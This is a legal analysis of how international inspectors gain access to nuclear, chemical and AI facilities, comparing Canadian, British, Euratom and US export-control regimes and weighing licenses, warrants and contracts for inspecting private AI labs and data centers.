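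Canada still uses warrants for chemical inspections. The Government of Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995) requires an international inspector to hold a certificate from the responsible minister, and its section 15 is headed "Warrant required where refusal of entry". Canada therefore draws roughly the same line between nuclear and chemical companies as the United States, even though the Fourth Amendment does not bind it.

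### Britain's nuclear law since it left Euratom

Britain joined Euratom in 1973, so for decades both Euratom and the IAEA inspected its nuclear plants. It left on January 31, 2020, but Euratom's rules continued to apply until the end of that year. New British agreements with the IAEA, including an Additional Protocol, then took effect.

The IAEA's access in Britain depends on two acts. The Nuclear Safeguards and Electricity (Finance) Act 1978 gives the agency's inspectors rights of access under the safeguards agreement and makes it an offense to obstruct them. The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 provides for complementary access. Parliament kept both acts when Britain left Euratom, and the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 allowed ministers to update them to refer to the new agreements.

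Britain's bigger task was to replace Euratom's everyday checks. Under the Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019, companies must describe their plants, keep accounts of their nuclear material and report to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has its own safeguards inspectors. Breaking the regulations can be an offense.

A British nuclear company must submit its nuclear material accounts to the national regulator, and it must admit IAEA inspectors because Parliament gave them access. Britain also licenses nuclear sites, but the inspectors' access doesn't depend on a license condition. Britain therefore avoids the American problem of having one rule for a licensed fuel plant and another for an unlicensed equipment factory.

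Like the United States, Britain can exclude plants for national security reasons. The IAEA then selects a few of the eligible plants, which have included Urenco's enrichment plant at Capenhurst.

### A minister's signature instead of a warrant

British chemical law gives companies much less room to refuse an inspection than its American equivalent. Section 25 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* lets the Secretary of State, a government minister, authorize an OPCW inspection in writing. The authorization must describe the area, state the type of inspection and name the inspectors. It gives the inspectors all the rights of access in the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, without requiring the company's consent.

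The company is entitled to see a copy of the authorization, but until the inspection has ended, section 25 forbids any legal challenge that would prevent or delay it. The minister can enlarge the area while the inspectors are on site, and the company must wait to challenge that too.

British officials escort the inspectors and can ask for help from the police, who may use reasonable force. Anyone who willfully obstructs the inspectors, or who refuses a request from the escort or the police without a reasonable excuse, commits an offense punishable by a fine.

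The same procedure applies to routine and challenge inspections. A British minister can authorize a challenge inspection on another country's suspicion alone, without the criminal warrant that would be needed if an American firm refused entry. Britain is therefore much better placed than the United States to meet the convention's deadlines.

Under section 29 of Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, a justice of the peace (a local magistrate) can issue a warrant to search for evidence if sworn information gives reasonable grounds to suspect an offense under the act. If officials believe there is a chemical weapon on private premises, section 5 lets the minister authorize a search when the occupier agrees. Without the occupier's agreement, officials must take sworn information to a justice.

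OPCW inspectors can enter a British factory without a warrant, but British officials generally need one to search the same factory for evidence of a crime. This division is sensible if the inspectors only check treaty compliance, but it would be harder to defend if ministers used an inspection to gather evidence for a prosecution without seeking a warrant.

A company could also object under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects business premises to some extent. In *Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France because its competition officials raided companies without a judge's approval. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), the court accepted that a proper review afterward can sometimes make up for the lack of a warrant.

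Section 25 allows a challenge afterward, and the authorization sets clear limits on the visit, so the law has a fair chance of being found compatible with the convention. If a British court found otherwise, it could declare the act incompatible but couldn't strike it down. Congress couldn't safely copy section 25 for American chemical plants, because American courts can refuse to apply a statute that violates the Fourth Amendment.

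### Euratom's own inspectors

The Euratom treaty, signed in 1957, now covers all members of the European Union. Article 77 makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for checking that companies don't divert nuclear material from its declared use. The treaty and its regulations bind companies directly, so Euratom doesn't need each country to make those obligations license conditions.

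Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation on Euratom safeguards, which replaced one from 2005, companies describe their plants and report their nuclear material to the Commission. The Commission can also set detailed arrangements for a particular plant, much like those in an American facility attachment, but it does so through a decision addressed to the company rather than by amending a license.

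Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty lets the European Commission send inspectors into member countries. It must consult a country before an inspector's first assignment there, but that consultation covers all of the inspector's later visits. Once they show their credentials, inspectors "shall at all times have access to all places and data" and to people who work with nuclear material, as far as their task requires. The government can send officials with them, but those officials may not delay the inspectors.

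Under Part 75, inspectors may enter only with the NRC's approval, but a company in Germany or France can't refuse a Euratom inspector on the grounds that its national regulator hasn't approved the visit.

If someone opposes an inspection, the European Commission must ask the President of the Court of Justice of the European Union for an order to enforce it. The President has three days to decide. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval without delay. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in, because Euratom has no police of its own.

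Under Euratom, companies have a standing duty to admit inspectors, and a judge can enforce it. The judge sits at an international court, so a government that sympathizes with the company can't rely on its own courts to block the inspection. The emergency order matters because a company could use the three days to move something.

Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty lets the European Commission punish companies that break the safeguards rules. It can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. The last penalty is consistent with Article 86, under which Euratom legally owns the plutonium and enriched uranium that companies use.

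The European Commission has used these powers against companies with poor accounts. In 1990 it put a fuel factory in Lingen, Germany, under outside administration after the company mistakenly shipped uranium to the United States. The company sued, and the Court of Justice rejected its case in 1993. Orders to force entry seem to have been rare or nonexistent, perhaps because companies know they would probably lose.

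Article 84 excludes certain material for military use from Euratom's powers, so France can keep Euratom inspectors away from its weapons program. Article 81 covers only the European Commission's inspectors. IAEA inspectors visit European plants under separate agreements, often alongside Euratom inspectors, and may need the support of national law. Germany, for example, has a statute that requires companies to tolerate IAEA inspections.

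Countries gave Euratom these powers when they joined a community with its own court and lawmaking institutions. A new inspection body without such institutions would find it much harder to get the same rights.

### Who owes what to whom

| Arrangement | Who owes the duty? | To whom? | What follows refusal? | Is a judge involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, licensed nuclear site | The licensee | The CNSC | Action against the license, a fine or prosecution | Only if there is a prosecution or the company goes to court |
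| Canada, nuclear work without a license | The company or person doing the work or holding the material | The CNSC, which can penalize a refusal to admit it or the IAEA | An administrative penalty | Not for the initial penalty |
| Britain, IAEA inspection | Those in charge of the site | IAEA inspectors, under British statute | Prosecution for obstruction | For a prosecution, but not for ordinary access |
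| Britain, OPCW inspection | Anyone the escort or police ask for help, and anyone who might obstruct the visit | British escorts and police, and the OPCW inspectors | Entry with police help, and a fine | Not before entry, though a court can review the visit afterward |
| Euratom | The company | The European Commission | An order for compulsory entry, and possible penalties | Yes, within three days, or after the order in an emergency |

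## What law now opens AI companies and data centers to outside inspectors?

As of December 2026, no law specifically gives an international body's inspectors the right to enter an AI company. European officials can demand access to a model, and a few American states require reports or audits. The closest parallel to a nuclear inspection is a condition the United States has attached to exports of AI chips, under which the foreign company running a data center agrees to admit American officials.

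### No federal license to build AI

An American company needs no federal license to train or release an AI model, so regulators cannot make admitting inspectors a condition of one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. It gave officials no right to enter company sites, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

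General laws still apply. The FBI can get a criminal warrant to search an AI company's offices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents and ask a court to enforce the demand. Under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, the FTC can also use its powers to help a foreign law enforcement agency, a term that covers some multinational organizations. An international body might therefore get documents from an AI company without any new law. But the investigation has to concern fraud, deception or something similar, and the FTC decides whether to help. An investigation into a company that lied to customers about safety tests might qualify, while one into a company that merely hid a training run probably wouldn't.

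Congress could create a license, but the published summaries of current proposals don't mention foreign or international inspectors. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, that would require AI companies to hold a public charter and send high-risk systems to government testing facilities. The pending AI Kill Switch Act, covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. Anthropic's draft bill would require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Congress could add international access to any of these proposals.

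### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company must explain how it uses outside assessors, but the act gives neither them nor state officials a right to enter its facilities. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

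New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires similar plans, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The department regularly sends examiners into banks, but the act relies on what AI companies publish and report.

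Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits from 2028. An auditor can't judge a company's safety work from its public documents alone, so the company will presumably have to open some internal records, and perhaps its offices. That access would be limited to the auditor's task, and a foreign official couldn't simply take it over. Illinois would also have trouble creating a role for treaty inspectors, because the Constitution leaves treaties to the federal government.

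### Evaluators by invitation

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, and an executive order that day told agencies to use it where the law allows. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It asks each company for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside assessments and a board committee to oversee the work.

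The outside assessments come from "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. A company could presumably choose a foreign evaluator, since the quoted wording requires only independence. It could also end the arrangement without breaking any law, although the accord suggests its steps might later become legal requirements.

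Anthropic made a more ambitious promise on September 12, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment. An evaluator who works inside a company could learn much more than an inspector who visits twice a year, including when staff begin training an unannounced model. But the evaluator gets only the access the company agrees to, and if the company withdraws that access, no regulator can order the company to restore it. The FTC might accuse a company of deception if it advertised its embedded evaluators after locking them out, but that wouldn't necessarily get them back in.

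Foreign officials already test American models by invitation. In late 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. If the company agrees, a foreign government can learn a good deal about an American model without a treaty or a warrant.

### What the European Commission can demand

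The European Union's AI Act gives officials access that a company can't simply refuse. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules also apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and other information. If these don't show whether a company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can require access through an API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline.

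A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with annual sales of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros. An American chemical company that defied a warrant would have to refuse entry for more than 30 years to owe that much in civil penalties. After an evaluation, the Commission can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

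Neither article lets officials enter a building. The EU could have included that power, since its competition law allows Commission officials to search company offices, and the Commission's Euratom inspectors visit nuclear plants.

Article 75 may go further for some products. As originally adopted, it gives the Commission's AI Office "all the powers of a market surveillance authority" (a national product safety regulator) over AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model. Under a 2019 EU regulation, those powers include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises. The Commission could try to use Article 75 to enter a chatbot maker's European offices, but the company could object that the 2019 regulation was written for national authorities and that the Commission needs a clearer power of its own. In November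 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting the article and leaving details of its powers to later rules, so it would be unwise to rely on Article 75 for a right of entry.

Remote access may be enough to test what a model can do, but it is much less useful for finding undisclosed models or checking what a company's data centers are running. The rules for general-purpose models also apply mainly to models offered on the EU market, so a company that keeps a powerful model for its own research may never have to show it to the Commission.

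Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. They must have technical expertise and be independent of AI providers, but the act sets no citizenship requirement, so a Japanese or American scientist could be appointed. That scientist would work for the Commission and be bound by its confidentiality rules, so an international AI body couldn't use Article 92 to send her in on its own behalf.

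### American inspectors in foreign data centers

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that escorts OPCW inspectors around American chemical plants, also sends its own officials to inspect companies abroad. It controls exports of advanced AI chips, which most operators of large data centers want, so it can make inspection a condition of exporting the chips.

BIS wrote this condition most clearly into the Data Center Validated End User program, which it created in October 2024. A validated end user is a foreign company that the US government has approved in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without applying for a license each time. Under the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the government would consider whether the operator agreed to "on-site compliance reviews by representatives of the United States Government". The reviews were meant to catch diversion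 of chips and misuse of their computing power.

The application asked for a great deal of information:

- current and potential customers, unless the law prevented the operator from naming them
- business ties to organizations on American sanctions and export control lists
- physical security and staff access at each site
- the network's design and service providers
- how much computing power the operator needed for each purpose

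Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments reviewed the application. If they approved it, BIS sent the company a letter listing the items it could receive and the conditions it had to meet. The conditions could include on-site reviews "as necessary" and a ban on supplying large amounts of computing power to countries of concern.

The operator then had to report twice a year on the chips it held, how it used them and who its customers were. Officials could inspect the supporting records on site. These duties are quite close to what Part 75 requires of a nuclear plant. Counting chips should be easier than measuring uranium in a fuel factory. Checking their use is harder, because a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is recommending films or training a dangerous model. Inspectors would therefore have to rely heavily on computer records and customer contracts.

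### The host government's part

Even if a company consents, American officials have no authority to inspect sites abroad without the host government's permission. BIS therefore considered whether the host country had given assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. A company that wanted approval had to get its national government to contact the Commerce and State Departments.

The United States has also sought such assurances outside the program. Alper and Nellis of Reuters wrote in a report on a draft rule from early 2026 that the administration already required them from Saudi Arabia for purchases of advanced chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to the Saudi company Humain and the Emirati company G42, subject to security and reporting requirements.

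BIS has long dealt with host governments when it makes ordinary end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine and is using American goods as promised. It can make these checks before it approves a license or after the goods arrive. In China, under a 2004 understanding, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and its officials take part, so the government can delay a check even when the company agrees to it.

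### What refusal costs

An operator that breaks its promise to admit officials can lose its approved status, and its suppliers must then apply for a license for each shipment. BIS can also withdraw the status for other reasons. In August 2025, it announced that it would end an older, general version of the status for the Chinese plants of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, though neither company had been accused of turning away inspectors.

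BIS can also place a company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods because suppliers can no longer use license exceptions. The Entity List is stricter, because suppliers need a license to sell a listed company any item its listing covers, and BIS often refuses to grant one.

In October 2022, BIS set a timetable for cases in which a foreign government prevents a check. If the check hasn't taken place within 60 days of the request, BIS begins moving the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, it begins adding the company to the Entity List. That December, BIS moved nine Russian companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List because it couldn't complete its checks.

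This policy gives companies a reason to press their own governments to admit the inspectors. It can also be unfair, because a company willing to admit them may lose its suppliers over a diplomatic dispute. The NRC, by contrast, punishes a licensee for its own conduct.

Export sanctions work best against a company that wants to keep buying. An operator that already has all the chips it needs has less to lose, and the United States can't send officials to switch off chips in a foreign building. But the Entity List can interrupt repairs and technical support, and the operator's equipment will eventually wear out or become obsolete.

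Sanctions can also arrive slowly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, over suspected chip smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but BIS didn't add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026. The company isn't known to have refused an inspection, so its case is better evidence of how slowly the government can act on suspicions than of how it would respond to a refusal.

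### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Validated end user status would have been one of the main ways for companies in most countries to buy chips in large numbers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes that it would also have given the US government a better view of foreign data centers. But in May 2025, the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the rule.

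By early 2026, US officials were drafting another worldwide system, which would require American permission for nearly all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). According to a summary by Capital Brief, purchases of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's latest chips would get a fairly simple review, while owners of larger clusters might have to accept visits by American officials. The host government would become involved if one company owned more than 200,000 of the chips in a single country.

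Alper and Nellis described a somewhat different draft, seen by Reuters, under which foreign firms seeking up to 100,000 chips would need assurances between governments, and installations of up to 200,000 could require visits from export control officials. Neither version took effect. The government withdrew the draft on March 13, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

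The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has replaced the AI Diffusion Rule with a narrower one, in force since November 19, 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from evading restrictions on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is roughly the full capacity of 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

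Suppose a data center in Norway has 1,000 H100s and wants to buy more. The supplier must first ask the operator whether Chinese companies own any of its customers, and the operator refuses to answer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the supplier must now presume a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt, even though no official has visited and the operator may have nothing to hide. If the doubt remains, the supplier can't ship the chips without a license. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that an operator who is unable to provide enough information raises the same warning sign.

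The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If the Norwegian operator later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary, it must get American permission, even if it bought the chips lawfully for another purpose. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that don't could "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

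Host governments have a reason to cooperate as well. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a license unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States. BIS will consider each country's cooperation when it reviews applications, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

Whether the program with the inspection condition still exists is less clear. Katten says the November rule ended it along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. But BIS had created the program three months before the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster says only that BIS removed "most of" that rule and doesn't list the program among the main changes. The original 2024 version may therefore have survived. Even if it didn't, BIS can still make end-use checks and attach conditions to individual licenses.

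The November rule may also be open to a legal challenge based on BIS's earlier positions. BIS used to advise that its export regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The older inspection condition is easier to defend, since the operator accepts it in return for chips that BIS clearly has the power to control.

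### Inspectors for one country

The officials who visit foreign data centers under these rules work for the United States and check compliance with American export law. They have no duty to report to other countries. If they found a company in Malaysia training a dangerous model for an American customer, they could tell Washington without telling Malaysia's neighbors. An IAEA inspector, by contrast, reports to an organization with members on both sides of a dispute. Other governments may accept visits by U.S. officials to get the chips, but they have little reason to treat an American finding as neutral.

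The export rules also don't cover data centers inside the United States, where several of the leading AI companies do much of their work. BIS can ask to inspect a data center in Riyadh as a condition of allowing chip sales to it, but an American operator that buys Nvidia chips for use in Texas exports nothing, so it needs no export license and doesn't have to agree to an on-site review.

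## Which model would get international inspectors into a private AI lab?

A treaty would need a license, a warrant or a contract to get international inspectors into a private American AI lab, and the best choice depends on what the inspectors want to see. Counting chips in a data center is somewhat like counting fuel assemblies at a reactor, but reading a research team's messages has no close precedent in nuclear or chemical inspection.

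### What the proposals ask for

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and undeclared data centers. Three involve site visits. At a data center, inspectors would compare the chips' identifying numbers with the declared inventory, look for tampering and examine activity logs. At a chip factory, they would estimate how many chips the machines could make. At an AI developer, they would review code, check that the company had run the required safety tests, and interview staff.

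In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that inspectors with access to the buildings could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, and that physical access can often make up for monitoring technology that isn't ready.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues would rely more on hardware, because the more an inspector sees, the more a country may fear for its security. One of their designs puts special monitoring equipment in data centers and uses a shared facility that all sides trust to check computations without revealing them. They assume that developers will learn to spread one training run over many sites, so small data centers would need checking too.

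A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more demanding because it is meant to stop dangerous AI development. Under Article VII, inspectors would continuously verify how operators use the chips at declared sites, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify. Article IX would allow auditors to work inside high-risk organizations, including former AI research companies. Challenge inspections of suspicious sites under Article X would require credible information and a majority vote of the treaty's executive council. The host country would then have 24 hours to grant access.

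*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question employees and use AI to search the files. This would let them enforce limits that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research on their own.

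Most of these proposals treat access as something one government grants another. Choussat and Khoja consider what would happen if the United States or China refused inspectors, but not if a company did. They point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's military bases. But those bases belonged to the governments that had signed the treaties, whereas most leading AI labs are private.

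Article IX of the draft treaty requires each country to have an agency that penalizes forbidden research, and to pass any laws needed to impose the penalties. Article X makes the country responsible for granting inspectors access, but it doesn't specify how officials should get in if a company refuses.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives national law the largest role. The international organization it proposes would certify countries, and each country's regulator would license and monitor its companies. No court has ruled on international inspection of an AI company, so we have to infer how the three legal routes would work for AI from nuclear, chemical and search law.

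### Four jobs for an inspector

A license is well suited to counting chips at a declared data center. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring one for sites with more than about 1,000 data-center chips. The license could require the operator to record its chips, report new purchases and admit inspectors, much as Part 75 requires a fuel plant to account for uranium. A warrant would also work, because choosing sites by lottery or on a regular schedule would give the judge neutral grounds for approving the visit. The delay in getting a warrant would do little harm, since it is hard to empty a large data center in two days without anyone noticing.

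The obvious model for a continuous presence in a lab is the nuclear power plant. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares embedded auditors with the American inspectors stationed at every US plant, who walk around, interview people and check the daily logs. A license could require an AI company to give auditors a desk and a pass. A warrant normally authorizes a search at a stated place and time, so the government would have to keep renewing it. A contract could also let auditors stay. The Soviet inspectors at the Hercules plant stayed for years, apparently with the company's agreement, but they mostly watched the gate, while an auditor in a lab would overhear the research.

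Research logs are harder to protect than chips because an employee can delete or alter them in seconds. A license could require the company to keep its logs and forbid it from deleting any once it receives notice of an inspection. A warrant can order a company to produce particular records, but one that covered every message in the company would probably be too broad. Permanent access to messages would also resemble a wiretap. Federal law generally forbids intercepting messages in transit without a participant's consent or a special court order, although many employers already get their staff to agree to monitoring.

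A company can agree by contract to show more of its research than Congress could safely demand. But it can't always sign away the rights of its customers and employees.

Licenses fail at undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues note that a developer could evade inspection by doing the work in an organization that isn't registered as an AI developer. Such an organization would have no license to lose, and probably no government contract either. Of the three models, only a warrant works against a company that has never dealt with the regulator.

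| Route | Speed | Reach | Sanction | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License | Slow to create, quick to use at licensed sites | Declared data centers and large developers | Orders, fines or loss of the license | Fairly low for counting chips, high for unlimited access to research |
| Warrant | Hours or days for each visit | Any site, if the judge has sufficient grounds | Penalties for defying the warrant | Low for a specific visit, high for a search of everything |
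| Contract | Quick if the company is willing | Companies that sign | Loss of the deal, or a lawsuit | Low if the inspection is connected to the deal |

### Would AI developers count as closely regulated?

At present, US courts almost certainly wouldn't treat AI development as a closely regulated industry, the kind that can be inspected without a warrant. The Institute for Justice, a legal group that campaigns against warrantless inspections, observes that the four such industries the Supreme Court has recognized generally either endanger life, like mines and guns, or have long been under close government supervision, like liquor. AI developers face a few state laws on reports and audits, which is much less regulation than coal mines face.

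A federal licensing law could change the answer, because the Supreme Court said in *Dewey* that a new industry could face warrantless inspections if Congress designed them carefully. The government would still have to show that AI development poses a clear and significant risk to the public, but a company that has publicly warned about its own technology would have a hard time arguing otherwise in court. According to Choussat and Khoja, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a July 2026 call for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

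But Congress would have to define the industry narrowly. A law covering everyone who develops AI would include students and small software firms, and courts might reject it for the same reason they rejected warrantless safety inspections of almost every workplace. A threshold based on the size of a training run or data center would be easier to defend, though it would leave out some dangerous work.

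A recent case about a Kansas kennel shows that a licensed business can still challenge warrantless inspections. State law required the licensed owner to make his premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. The Tenth Circuit (2024) sent the case back to determine whether the business was closely regulated and, if so, whether warrantless inspections were reasonable. According to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the court also revived the owner's claim that Kansas had unlawfully made him give up Fourth Amendment rights to get a license.

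The court held only that the lower court had dismissed the claim too soon, and didn't decide whether the condition was lawful. But an AI license that required companies to consent to any inspection would invite the same challenge. Congress would be safer specifying what inspectors may examine, when they may come and how they choose sites. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* describes a case in which a court found that cannabis inspectors had too much discretion.

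Companies would also argue about what the inspection is for. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York Second Circuit* contends that an administrative search is reasonable only if it is connected to the government's interest. Counting chips to enforce a limit on computing power would easily meet that test, but reading every employee's messages in case one mentions a secret project probably wouldn't.

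Congress could reduce the risk by letting companies put objections to a judge before they face any penalty, as *Patel* requires outside closely regulated industries. The delay would hardly hinder inspectors at a data center, because the chips would still be there the next day. For research logs, Congress could require the company to preserve the files while the judge decides.

### The customers inside the data center

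Many data centers rent their chips to other companies, so inspecting one business can expose the files of hundreds of others. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that cloud customers can reasonably expect privacy when they encrypt their data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer services that keep even the cloud company from reading customers' data. The operator holds the license, and a customer may never have agreed to its terms.

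Lu writes that records of how many chips a customer used, and for how long, have weaker constitutional protection than the customer's encrypted files. A rule requiring the cloud company to search those files could also make the company a government agent, and its searches would then have to comply with the Fourth Amendment.

The distinction comes partly from cases about child abuse images. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google wasn't acting for the government when it searched for such images on its own initiative, even though the law required it to report any it found. By that reasoning, a cloud company could probably report a large training run it already knew about, but a duty to search every customer's account for one would be much riskier.

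Inspectors could therefore learn from the operator that a customer had used 5,000 chips for two months, but they might need a warrant to find out what the customer was doing with them.

### Does a license to develop AI restrict speech?

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before people speak or publish. AI developers can argue that writing code and publishing research are speech, so requiring a license to develop AI would mean requiring permission to speak.

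Scher discusses two cases that developers would cite. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. A trial judge blocked the article, but the case was dismissed before a higher court ruled. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a challenge to export controls on encryption, an appeals court treated computer code as protected speech but later withdrew its opinion. Other courts may find the reasoning in either case persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

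The government's best answer is that it regulates what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted the software's function. A license to operate 10,000 chips is even easier to defend, since it covers equipment and applies regardless of what the owner wants to say.

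A license for large training runs would be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because a developer could argue that the model is a form of expression. A license to do AI research at all would be the most vulnerable, especially if officials could refuse it because they disliked the idea proposed. Lu similarly argues that requiring companies to report objective figures, such as the length of a training run, is probably lawful, but that demanding their subjective assessments is more doubtful. Forcing a cloud company to write decryption software would likely count as compelled speech.

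If Congress wants licenses mainly to get inspectors in, it should probably license data centers first. Warrants avoid most of the speech problem because nobody needs permission before starting research. But a judge would still have to be careful with a warrant for unpublished papers. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), a case about the search of a student newspaper, the Supreme Court called for particular precision when officials look for material that the First Amendment may protect.

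### One request, two buildings

Suppose the United States has joined an AI treaty that requires access within 24 hours. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the treaty's inspectors ask to enter two buildings. They chose the first, a declared data center in Iowa, by lottery for a routine count of its 20,000 chips. The second is the Seattle office of an unlicensed start-up. A former employee says the start-up is carrying out a forbidden training run on rented chips. Officials notify both owners at 10 a.m., and both refuse.

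If the Iowa operator has a license, it breaks the terms as soon as it refuses the inspectors. The regulator orders it to admit them and, if Congress has allowed this, to switch off its chips until it does. If the operator normally rents each chip for $2 an hour, the shutdown costs it $960,000 a day, about 20 times the maximum daily civil penalty for turning away chemical weapons inspectors. The operator may well give in within hours. If it doesn't, the regulator still needs a court order to get the inspectors inside.

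The start-up in Seattle has no license for the regulator to suspend, but it rents its chips from a cloud company that has one. The regulator can require that company to preserve its usage records and hand them over. Those records might show that the start-up has been using far more chips than an ordinary software business would need.

If AI law copies the chemical rules, each owner has four hours to consent, until 2 p.m. The government then has 19 hours to get its warrants before the treaty deadline. The Iowa warrant is easy to get. The affidavit explains the lottery, and a judge signs the warrant that evening. The inspectors can enter at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and an operator that still refuses is defying a judge's order.

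The warrant needed to inspect the Seattle start-up depends on which statute Congress has copied. If it copied the chemical weapons act, the government would need a criminal warrant. If it copied the Additional Protocol law, the government could get a warrant with evidence of a faulty declaration, but the start-up hasn't filed a declaration. Congress would also need to make failure to declare a large training run a ground for a warrant.

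A signed statement from the former employee, supported by the cloud company's records, might persuade the judge, but an anonymous tip alone probably wouldn't. Article X lets whistleblowers report anonymously, which protects them but gives the judge less reason to believe the accusation.

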